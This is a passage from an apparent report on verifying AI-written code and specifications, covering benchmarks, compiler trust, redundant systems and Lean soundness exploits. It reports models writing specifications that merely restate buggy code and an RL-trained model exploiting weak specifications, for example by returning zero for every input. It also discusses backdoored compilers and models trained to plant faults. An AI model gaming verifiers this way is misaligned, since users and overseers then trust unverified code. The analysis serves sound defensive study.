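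Sosso and colleagues tried to close this gap by asking Claude for every reasonable reading of each of 105 descriptions. Claude wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched the reference. So a model can list several interpretations and still omit the one the expert intended.

Engineers can specify whole systems in TLA+, a language for describing the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then explores every reachable state to see whether chosen properties hold. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 openly available models on 26 systems, and only 8.6% of the specifications passed the model checker under the best prompting method. The other three methods scored zero because of tool errors. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) provide 403 model-checked specifications in *TLA+-Bench* for larger tests of this kind. They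 object to scoring a specification by how closely its text resembles a reference, because resemblance doesn't show that it is correct. Passing a model checker is better evidence, but it covers only the properties that someone chose to check.

### Specifications written beside faulty code

Konstantinou and colleagues found that models write worse tests for a faulty program when they can see it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in specifications. They took 500 correct and 903 wrong C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro the problem and one program, without any hint about whether it worked, and had each model write a specification. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. If the specification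 is good, a wrong program should fail this check.

Most of the wrong programs failed, but often because the specification was itself wrong or had syntax errors. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that Wang and colleagues classified as faithful to the problem. In 185 of 2,709 attempts, a wrong program passed. The specification repeated the program's mistake in 111 of these and was too weak to rule it out in the other 74. A script made these classifications by running up to 40 tests on each program, and its classifications agreed only moderately with the researchers' own reading of 150 specifications. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the results.

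Frama-C verified only 18.5% of the correct programs, compared with 6.8% of the wrong ones. By Aksu's formula, a successful verification multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 2.7. The factor is 6.9 for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Removing the problem description made verification succeed more often. Given only the code, the models wrote specifications that Frama-C could verify for 22.7% of the correct programs. One task shows why this isn't an improvement. The task was to compute the number of cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows by one layer at each step, and the program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given the description, it specified the growth layer by layer, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula gives the same result. When it was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, so the proof succeeded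 at once but established only that the formula equals itself.

Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the specification from the description before they saw the code. This alone raised the number of faithful specifications for the wrong programs only from 676 to 680. Several rounds of revision, guided by the verifier's messages and a model acting as judge, raised it to 799, or 29.5%, although GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer after the revisions. When verification fails, a model can make the error message disappear by changing the specification to fit the program.

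### Whether code and specification determine each other

A tool can compare a specification with the code even without trusted examples or a reference specification. An ordinary verifier checks only that the code meets the specification. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the specification allows anything that the code doesn't do. The benchmark has 2,389 problems in Dafny and needs no reference specifications for these checks.

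One of their examples is a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its specification requires only that the result be at least `a`:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The check has three steps:

1. Dafny verifies that the code meets the specification. The larger number is never less than `a`, so this succeeds.
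2. A script introduces an arbitrary value for `m` and assumes nothing about it except that it meets the specification.
3. Dafny tries to prove that this value must equal the code's output. If `a` is 3 and `b` is 5, the value could be 4, but the code returns 5. The proof fails, and the specification is too weak.

If the specification also required `m` to be at least `b`, 6 would still meet it. Requiring `m` to equal `a` or `b` as well leaves only one possible value, so the code and the specification are then equivalent.

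Checking that the code and specification are equivalent catches omissions in the specification that would let a useless program pass an ordinary verifier. But it can't catch a mistake that the code and specification share. Suppose the user wanted the smaller of two numbers, but the model misread the request and wrote a function that returns the larger one, with a complete specification of that function. The pair would pass because the code and specification match exactly. The checking is therefore still circular, since both rest on the same misreading.

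The test can also reject a correct specification. A restaurant that doesn't mind who pays the odd penny when a bill is split wants a specification that permits several answers, but a program returns only one of them. Zeng and colleagues treat this freedom as ambiguity, even when it is deliberate.

In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, three models from 2025 wrote both code and specifications for newly composed problems. GPT-5 was best at making the two equivalent, but succeeded on only 2.65% of the problems in four attempts. In many of the equivalent pairs, the program was a simplified one that didn't do what the problem asked, and the specification shared its mistake, so the pair passed the equivalence check. Zeng and colleagues noticed this only because a second step compared each specification with the original request.

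### Comparing the specification with the description

That second step comes from Clover, a method published in 2024 by Chuyue Sun and three co-authors. Clover compares the code, its specification (written as formal annotations) and the description in ordinary language. The verifier can check the code against the specification. To compare the specification with the description, Zeng and colleagues have one model write a new description from the specification alone. Another model then judges whether the new description means the same as the original.

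For `Max` with its weak specification, the new description might be "returns a number that is at least as large as the first input". A judge should notice that this is not the same as returning the larger of two numbers. Because the comparison uses the user's own words, it can also catch the misreading of "smaller" as "larger", which the equivalence check could not, as long as the models read those words correctly.

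The method is much weaker when those words have two meanings. Suppose a user asks for a function that "removes duplicates from a list". Given `[1, 2, 2]`, the function could keep one copy of each item and return `[1, 2]`, or drop every repeated item and return `[1]`. If a model uses the first reading for both the code and the annotations, the new description will be something like "keeps one copy of each item". A judge with the same tendency will accept that description as a match for the request. All three comparisons then succeed, even if the user wanted `[1]`.

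The models also make ordinary mistakes in these comparisons. When Zeng and colleagues had Grok 4 describe specifications that had already passed a filter, Claude judged 83% of the descriptions accurate. They also report that Clover's use of models as judges leads to high error rates. On CloverBench, the Clover project's collection of expert-checked examples, only 61% of the specifications and programs were equivalent.

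Clover has another check that depends less on a judge. A model writes an ordinary program from the specification alone, and a tool runs the program on tests. Zeng and colleagues used tests from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, so the expected answers came from outside the models. If the tests include `[1, 2, 2]`, the expected answer shows what "duplicates" means.

### Training a model on weak specifications

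A model rewarded for passing a verifier may learn to look for weak specifications. Max Tan observed this in a 2026 master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. A model with seven billion parameters wrote several Dafny programs for each task, and the training made high-scoring programs more likely. A program scored 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. A separate check gave no credit to programs that changed the specification or switched off the verifier.

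On 265 tasks that the model had not trained on, the average score rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%. At that peak, at least 53% of the programs must have been verified; the score differs from the exact share because it includes partial credit. After Tan read some of the programs, the gain no longer looked like rapid progress in writing verified software.

One task was a packing problem whose specification required only that the answer not be negative. The trained model wrote a program that returned zero for every input. The program is useless, but it meets the specification, so the verifier was right to accept it. In another task, the specification included a function that calculated the remaining area of a farm, and the model's program called that function instead of calculating the area itself. This solution shows little about the model's ability, but it is less worrying because a user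 who wanted the area would still get the right number.

Tan found these patterns in the outputs for five tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 58.1% came from them. The patterns do show that a model can learn to exploit a specification without altering it. Guards against editing the theorem, like those in the proof benchmarks, would not have prevented this.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Only 1,149 met the standard. The small model was trained on these and reached an average score of 24.7%, then fell back to 9.7%. A later experiment with a larger model ended with 31.1% of tasks verified.

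The thesis summarises this as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is an average score that includes partial credit, and a model could in principle reach it without verifying any programs if 97% of them compiled. The second is the share of tasks that a model with 30 billion parameters verified within four attempts, using the verifier's error messages. That model started at 5.4%, so the rise from there is a better measure of what its training achieved. The extra attempts mattered little, since 87 of its 90 successes in the logged test runs came on the first attempt. Tan acknowledges that the comparison mixes several changes.

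The filter removed many tasks that were easy to exploit, but it relied on Claude's judgement of what each task was meant to require. If Claude accepted a weak specification as faithful, training could still reward a program that exploited it.

### Mistakes in specifications by experts

The benchmarks provide indirect evidence on whether experts can confirm that a model's specification is right by reading it, because experts wrote many of the reference specifications and other people reviewed them.

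Sosso and colleagues sorted the 80 faulty references in CLEVER by cause. In 48, the writer had made a mistake in Lean, most often writing "and" where they meant "if … then". Suppose a function must return zero if its input list is empty. Using "and" would instead require the list to be empty and the result to be zero, which no program can satisfy when the list has items. Another 12 specifications grouped their conditions wrongly. In 21 cases, the writer had misinterpreted the description. Claude's specifications had almost none of the mistakes in Lean. Their faults were mostly missing requirements, which a syntax check cannot detect.

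Comparing two specifications for the same description exposed more faults than trying to prove programs correct, which revealed only about half of the faulty references. For 34 of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or supporting definition, Claude's agent wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty version.

CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them, so any two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences. A team can guard against this by also requiring a program that meets each specification.

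Zeng and colleagues examined 50 verified Dafny programs with expert-written specifications. The Clover project had already found faults in five of them, and Zeng and colleagues used the equivalence check to find nine more, some of them in the code. They could repair only eight of the 14. At least one of the faults is debatable. Zeng and colleagues criticise the specification of a function that swaps the first and last items of an array because it doesn't require the array to keep its length, but an array's length can't change in Dafny.

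These figures measure how often specialists' mistakes survived review, not how well an engineer or a customer would judge a specification that a model had just written. Non-specialists would probably be worse at spotting a misplaced "and", but they may know better than any specialist what the software is for.

### Asking the people who want the software

The checks differ in how much they can reveal about intent:

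| Check | What it compares | What comes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The code with the specification | Nothing, if a model wrote both |
| Equivalence score | The code with the specification, in both directions | Nothing, if a model wrote both |
| Translation back into ordinary language | The specification with the original request | The wording of the request |
| Reference specification | Two specifications | An expert's reading of the request |
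| Right and wrong examples | The specification with particular outputs | A decision about each example, if people chose it |
| Question to the user | Two or more readings of the request | A decision that the request left open |

The first two can find contradictions and omissions in a model's work, but they can't add to what the model understood. Translation back into ordinary language uses the request a second time, which helps if the model misread the request but not if the request left the point out. The last three can bring in decisions that people have made. An example does this only if it covers the point in dispute, and a reference does it only if the expert knew what the user wanted.

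VeriEquivBench is designed so that, after the code and specification pass the equivalence check, the user reads the translated description and corrects it if necessary. In the experiments, Claude did this instead of the user. This made it possible to score thousands of solutions, but it replaced the only source of new information with another model's reading of the same request.

A description in ordinary language may not be the best thing to show a user, because it can be ambiguous. "Removes duplicates from the list" looks right both to someone who wants to keep one copy of each repeated item and to someone who wants to drop repeated items entirely. Yang and colleagues say their method needs only a request, a function signature (the types of its inputs and output) and some right and wrong examples from the user. It doesn't need a program or a reference specification.

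Choosing good examples is hard, because a user who has never thought about repeated items won't give an example that contains them. A model could help. Claude wrote 290 readings of 105 descriptions for Sosso and colleagues, and wherever two readings of a description disagree, some input produces different outputs. A tool could show the user `[1, 2, 2]` with both possible outputs and ask which one they want. The answer would rule out one reading for every input, not just this one, and a proof checker could then check the code against the remaining reading.

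Such questions can offer users the right interpretation only if the model generates it, and Claude's lists often omitted the one in the reference. Users can also answer carelessly or change their minds. None of these experiments put the questions to real users, so they don't show how often people would choose correctly or how many questions they would tolerate.

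## Diverse tools and systems in use

Engineers used separately built programs to check compilers, fly aircraft and run a blockchain long before language models. Compilers have the longest record. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a processor runs. It is part of the trusted base of nearly every other program, and is itself a program that another compiler had to translate.

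### A corrupted compiler with clean source code

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that plants a fault in another program without leaving a trace in the source code of either. The attack works because the C compiler is written in C, so an older copy of the compiler has to compile each new version.

Thompson first showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source doesn't contain. Suppose programmers want the symbol `\v` to stand for a vertical tab, which has character code 11. The existing compiler can't interpret the symbol, so they write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler can interpret `\v`, so they can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, and every later compiler will get the number from the one before it.

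The attack spreads in the same way:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password he knew.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source.

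Anyone who read the source of either program afterwards would find nothing wrong, and recompiling the clean source would reproduce the corruption. Thompson added that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same attack.

Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed when Thompson tried the attack. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson subverted another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it. According to a set of personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, someone noticed that a bug in the attack made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the corruption while fixing the bug.

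### Compiling the same source twice

The corruption survives because every new compiler descends from a corrupted one. Henry Spencer suggested in 1998 that a second compiler could break this chain. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the method in detail. Suppose a team has the machine code of a suspect compiler, A, and its supposed source code, and that A's makers say they built it by having the compiler compile itself. The team also has a compiler from elsewhere, T. It then takes three steps:

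1. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, has different machine code from A, because T translates in its own way. But B should behave as A's source says.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B, to produce C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is a faithful translation of its source, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they compile code by the same rules. They should produce the same machine code from the same input, and C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions, C will lack them and the comparison will fail. A can't affect how C is produced, because A never runs during these steps.

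The method depends on several assumptions. T must understand the language of A's source, including any non-standard features it uses. A's source must describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The team must reproduce every setting that affected the original build. The team must also have good reason to believe that T, the computers used and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would affect the result. Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover to show that, under assumptions like these, a match means A's machine code corresponds to its source. A match does not mean the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

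Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail on the same inputs matters less here. Their programs had to agree on a million inputs, but the two compilers only have to translate A's source. The team is also looking for a deliberate addition, and two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same one by accident.

An attacker could still corrupt both compilers. A team can make that harder by repeating the check with more compilers, all of which the attacker would have to corrupt. It can also write its own compiler as T, which can be slow and simple because it only has to compile one program. People could read a small enough T in full or even prove it correct, and the regress would then end in something they can inspect.

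Wheeler tried the method on three kinds of compiler. The first, a small C compiler called tcc, initially failed the comparison because of faults that were not malicious. It mishandled some 8-bit numbers and left a few unused bytes without a fixed value. After Wheeler corrected these faults, the files matched.

The second test used a pair of Lisp compilers that another researcher had written, one honest and one corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves from the honest source, so the simpler check of self-reproduction did not reveal the corruption, but diverse double-compiling did. The differences between the files showed that the corrupted compiler was looking for a login program.

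The third test was on GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers, with Intel's compiler as T. Wheeler spent a long time tracing a mismatch to GCC's build process, which copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. After he fixed this, the results were identical. The test shows that the method works on a large compiler, but not that the copies of GCC on people's computers were clean, because Wheeler built the tested copy himself. The Fedora project had not recorded enough information for him to reproduce the one it distributed.

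### Why the method does not carry over to trained models

A similar check for language models would be useful in case somebody had trained one to plant faults in the code it writes. The closest equivalents to source code and machine code are the model's training data and program, and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. But the rules of C determine what a compiler's source must do, and no such rules determine which answers a model should learn from a collection of text. Even when nobody has tampered with the training, two runs on the same data usually produce different weights and sometimes different answers, so a mismatch would not be a sign of tampering.

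Developers could make training repeatable by fixing every random choice. But the check needs a second, different set of tools, which may add the same numbers in a different order. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training builds on a huge number of such sums, so tiny differences can grow.

Even identical weights would show only that the model came from that data. People can read a compiler's source to look for malicious code, but they couldn't work out how a model will behave by reading its training data.

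Comparing the programs that two models write doesn't solve the problem either. Two correct programs for the same request can have different text, so a team has to compare what they do on particular inputs. This is N-version programming again, and it may miss a planted fault that affects only inputs nobody tries. A team can still use diverse double-compiling on the compiler that translates AI-written code, even if a model wrote that compiler.

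### Random programs for C compilers

Comparing compilers can also reveal their accidental mistakes. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In a method called differential testing, they compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the printed outputs, each a single number calculated from the program's final data.

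If two compilers give different results for the same program, at least one is wrong, unless the C standard allows more than one result. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose among several options. Two correct compilers can give different results in these cases, just as two correct bill splitters can charge the odd penny to different people. Much of Csmith's code is there to avoid these cases, so that every program it writes has only one correct result.

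In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, to 11 development teams. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, even the formally verified CompCert, whose faults were in parts the proof did not cover.

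The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. The comparison would have missed a mistake that every compiler made. But if shared mistakes were common, some would probably affect only two or three compilers, and the other compilers' results would have revealed them. The absence of such cases is therefore good evidence that these compilers rarely fail together on programs like those Csmith generates.

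Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the compilers work differently inside. A compiler converts a program into an internal form and then improves it in many steps, and most of the bugs were in those steps. GCC and LLVM use different internal forms, so their developers face different problems even though both compilers translate C. In the missile experiments, by contrast, much of the difficulty, such as the circle conditions, was in the specification that every programmer had to follow.

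This is a hypothesis, and Csmith could not test the other half of it. The tool concentrates on the compiler stages that optimize the program, and in 2011 it did not generate strings or floating-point numbers, so its results provide little evidence about whether compiler writers misread the same passages of the standard. One case suggests that their readings can coincide. The 1999 C standard does not explicitly make the remainder of dividing the smallest integer by −1 undefined, but most compilers treat it as undefined.

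If the explanation is right, comparing programs written by different models should expose mistakes in how each program works more reliably than misunderstandings of the request. The advantage may also be smaller than it was for GCC and LLVM, which grew out of separate projects, because models that learned from the same public code may choose the same internal design.

### An existing compiler as the oracle for a new one

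In early 2026, Anthropic used GCC to find faults in a C compiler that its AI agents were writing, the 100,000-line compiler that de Moura discusses. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the 16 agents made good progress while they had many separate tests to pass. When they began to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They could not tell from a broken kernel which of its many files the compiler had translated wrongly.

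Carlini therefore wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the program compiled some of those files with GCC as well and tried again. If one file in 1,000 is at fault and each round halves the number of suspects, ten rounds are enough to find it. This let different agents work on different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those required a further search.

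GCC served as the oracle by supplying compiled files that the agents could assume were right. The test was whether a kernel built from both compilers' files worked. Nobody compared the compilers' machine code, which would differ even if both were correct. The checking was not circular, because GCC had existed for decades before Claude wrote any of the new compiler. But a kernel can work while containing a mistranslated function that nobody has used yet.

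The project depended on GCC in other ways too. The new compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own. It called GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 computers. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Anyone using Claude's compiler as the second compiler in Wheeler's check on GCC would have to replace GCC's assembler and linker, since a corrupted version of either could affect the result.

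Carlini writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Few projects start with a mature program that already does the same job.

### An identical backup and different ones

The first Ariane 5 rocket had two units to measure its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the standby unit shut down, and the active unit soon did the same. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

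According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software in both units tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal movement into an integer, but the number was too large. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where engineers had reasoned that the number would stay within limits. They had protected four of the seven conversions at risk, but not this one. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and the developers had kept it only for consistency with Ariane 4.

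The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. That makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the backup will probably still work. But two copies of the same program respond to the same input in the same way, so both working units shut down.

Separately written software might not have saved the rocket. Another team might have protected the conversion or stored the number in a larger format, but the specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, so neither team would have learned from it how large the number could become. A ground test would have been cheaper than a second version of the software, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a test with simulated data from the planned flight would have exposed the failure.

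Some aircraft makers vary the designs of their redundant flight computers as well as duplicating them. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software. Each of the Boeing 777's main flight computers has three different processors, which run the same source program built with three different compilers. Boeing's design protects against a faulty chip or compiler, including most compiler bugs of the kind that Csmith finds, but a mistake in the source program would reach all three processors. Airbus's design can also catch many programming mistakes, though both kinds of computer could still fail if their shared requirements were wrong.

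### Ethereum's separate clients

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. Several teams have written separate programs, called clients, that run on these computers and follow the same protocol. Participants called validators deposit the network's currency, ether (ETH), and vote on new blocks of transactions. The network can finalise blocks only while validators holding at least two thirds of the deposited ether are voting.

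On 4 December 2025, shortly after the Fusaka upgrade, nearly all computers running the client Prysm ran out of resources while processing certain votes, according to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*. Old votes made the client reconstruct earlier states of the blockchain, which takes a lot of computation. *Post Fusaka issues summary* reports that operators could fix the problem by restarting with a different setting.

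Patrick, in *What broke Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade?*, reports that participation fell to 75% and validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. Data Always (2025), in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, adds that more than 30% of scheduled blocks were missing at the worst point, but the network never stopped finalising. Clients other than Prysm received the same votes and kept working. If validators with 40% of the deposits had been using Prysm, participation could have fallen to about 60%, below the two thirds needed to finalise.

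Separate clients had given less protection in May 2023, when, Cointelegraph reports, Ethereum lost finality twice within 24 hours because of bugs in both Prysm and another client, Teku. Two clients are unlikely to fail on the same day by chance, so their failures were probably not independent. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* says that votes referring to an earlier point in the blockchain forced Prysm to recalculate old states, a problem that closely resembles the later one. Evidently, a weakness of this kind can return after developers have fixed one instance of it.

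In another incident, five days after the Prysm failure, the clients caught an error by BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks. BuilderNet had missed a change to a software component it relied on, so when new network settings took effect, it calculated one value in its blocks incorrectly. The network rejected them and accepted only three of BuilderNet's blocks in 55 minutes (BuilderNet, 2025). The protocol fixes this value exactly, so the clients didn't have to judge whether BuilderNet's figure was reasonable.

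Client diversity works only if no client dominates. If validators with more than two thirds of the deposits all ran the same client, and that client accepted an invalid block, they could finalise the block even though every other client rejected it.

### When diversity has worked

Diverse programs have been most useful for checking when people could compare exact outputs. Wheeler compared files bit for bit, the Csmith team compared printed numbers, and Ethereum's clients compare values that the protocol defines. It also helped that the programs worked differently inside, as GCC and LLVM do. In each case, the specification was settled before the comparison began, or the tests avoided cases it left open, as Csmith's do.

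AI-written code often fails at least one of these conditions. If the restaurant asks two models for an attractive ordering page, for example, both pages may be good but have almost nothing in common. Comparing them would show differences everywhere without identifying a mistake.

Records from systems in use also don't show how much of their success is due to diversity. Knight and Leveson could compare single programs with majority votes on the same inputs, but there is no version of Ethereum to compare in which everyone uses one client and the money saved by building only one is spent on testing it. Airliners with dissimilar computers also have extensive testing, trained pilots and mechanical safeguards, so a good safety record doesn't show whether the dissimilar computers prevented accidents.

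Running several programs also means having more bugs. If each of five clients has an independent 2% chance of a serious failure each year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Ethereum accepts more frequent small failures to make a total failure less likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often clients fail together, and there have been too few incidents to estimate that.

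Even a long record without any joint failure has limited value when the required reliability is very high. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and conditions stay the same, its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. If a fleet flew 100 million hours without its different computers failing together, the rate of joint failures would therefore probably be below 3 in 100 million hours. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a joint failure. The calculation also counts only the failures that somebody noticed, so it leaves out cases where two programs give the same wrong answer and nothing breaks.

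## Faults found in verified software and proof checkers

Rare faults can take a long time to show up in use, so researchers have also searched for them in verified programs, using random inputs, code review and, more recently, AI agents. Most of the faults they found were in parts that no proof covered. Some were in specifications, and in 2026 several were in Lean's kernel, on which every Lean proof depends.

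### A compiler and three distributed systems

When Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, the faults they found in the verified compiler CompCert were in unproved parts, such as the front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the later stages. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that CompCert's middle stages, which optimize the program, had none of the bugs they had found in those stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested where Csmith could not make it produce wrong code.

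This is unusually good evidence for formal proof, because the same tool tested verified and unverified compilers for the same language. The comparison is slightly biased towards CompCert, which optimizes less than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer chances to go wrong.

Distributed systems run on several computers and have to stay consistent when messages get lost or a machine crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

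The bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, as quoted by Faria (2017), reports that more than eight months of searching found no bugs in the distributed protocols. The proofs were mainly about these protocols.

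MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* lists ways a specification can be too weak, such as leaving open whether a request may take effect more than once. If a payment request gets no reply and the customer's computer sends it again, a system that charges the customer twice could satisfy such a specification.

### A verified compression library under attack

AI agents have made such attacks much less work. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that AI agents wrote and verified. A programmer gave a Claude agent the code without its theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105.8 million times.

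They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed two faults outside it:

- The archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything, accepted a file's claim about its own size. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, had a buffer overflow. When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the runtime's size calculation exceeded the largest number it could store and wrapped round to a small one. The program could then write far more data than it had reserved space for.

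Lean (2026) confirmed the overflow in its release notes for version 4.29.1, which came out in April. The developers fixed it and added checks so that similar mistakes would stop a program instead of corrupting its memory. The notes don't cover the archive parser because it belongs to lean-zip.

A few weeks before the attack, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described the library as proved correct "for every possible input". But the main theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed from less than a gigabyte of data. An attacker can write a file that no compressor would produce, and the theorem doesn't cover such a file.

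The clean result for the verified code may also be due more to Lean than to the theorem. The Claude agent attributed it to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved correct. An unverified Lean program might have done as well, but the experiment didn't include one. The fuzzing tools looked for crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a wrong output.

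### The dispute over libcrux

The finder and the maintainers agree about the overflow in Lean's runtime, but those who reported bugs in libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen (also known as CE Labs), disagree with the company. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) objected that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified, with "the highest level of assurance", although it contained serious bugs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), also from Symbolic Software, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

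Nine of the faults were in code without proofs. One caused real decryption failures in part of the encryption used by the messaging service Signal, because different versions of the code handled byte order differently. After a counter overflowed, another fault could make the program reuse a number that must be used only once.

The other four faults were in specifications and proofs. For ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, Kobeissi found a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof about how the program converts data for storage. For ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, a wrong specification of multiplication made other proofs unsound.

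Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* gives the maintainers' side. The company acknowledges several bugs in HACL*, an older verified library, over nine years of use. It also claimed that nobody had found bugs in the verified code of libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes and disputes that claim.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as verified code. Kobeissi's four faults are in specifications and proofs, so the program that users run may still be correct. But if a specification requires a wrong result, either the program has the same mistake or the proof does not validly show that the program meets the specification.

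Cryspen's proofs are about a translation of its Rust code into F*, a language for verification, so even a sound proof might not apply to the Rust code itself. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes three kinds of gap between the Rust code and what the proofs cover, including translation steps that distort the program.

Cryspen has admitted one failing, its handling of the public warnings about the faults. Its co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically as the code changed.

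### Invalid proofs that Lean accepted

A soundness fault lets a proof checker accept a false statement, and a single one can be enough to "prove" that any program is correct. Earlier versions of HOL Light, Rocq and Mizar had soundness faults. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Isabelle has had them too and warns that somebody could discover a "monstrous" new bug tomorrow.

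Two of the invalid proofs people wrote for Lean in 2026 concern Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January, contains one that is a few lines long. The proof gives the kernel a whole number with an impossible value and derives a contradiction. It also passed SafeVerify, a separate tool for checking submitted proofs.

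The other did not require a fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both results could therefore show that an empty text was not empty. The security firm found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and the remaining fixes followed within five days.

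Lean marked this proof with the usual blue ticks, but the problem was visible in a list of the proof's axioms. An ordinary Lean proof may use three standard axioms. This one used a fourth, which stated that the result of a compiled calculation was correct. Anyone who allowed only the standard three would have rejected the proof.

Listing a proof's axioms doesn't help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof that uses none. In July, Patrick Hulin found such a soundness fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit it only through a metaprogram, which is code that builds proofs and runs while Lean processes a file. Metaprograms make Lean flexible, but a malicious one can interfere with the kernel running beside it. Lean's developers pointed out that attackers could already use metaprograms to cheat in cruder ways.

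### How comparator checks an untrusted proof

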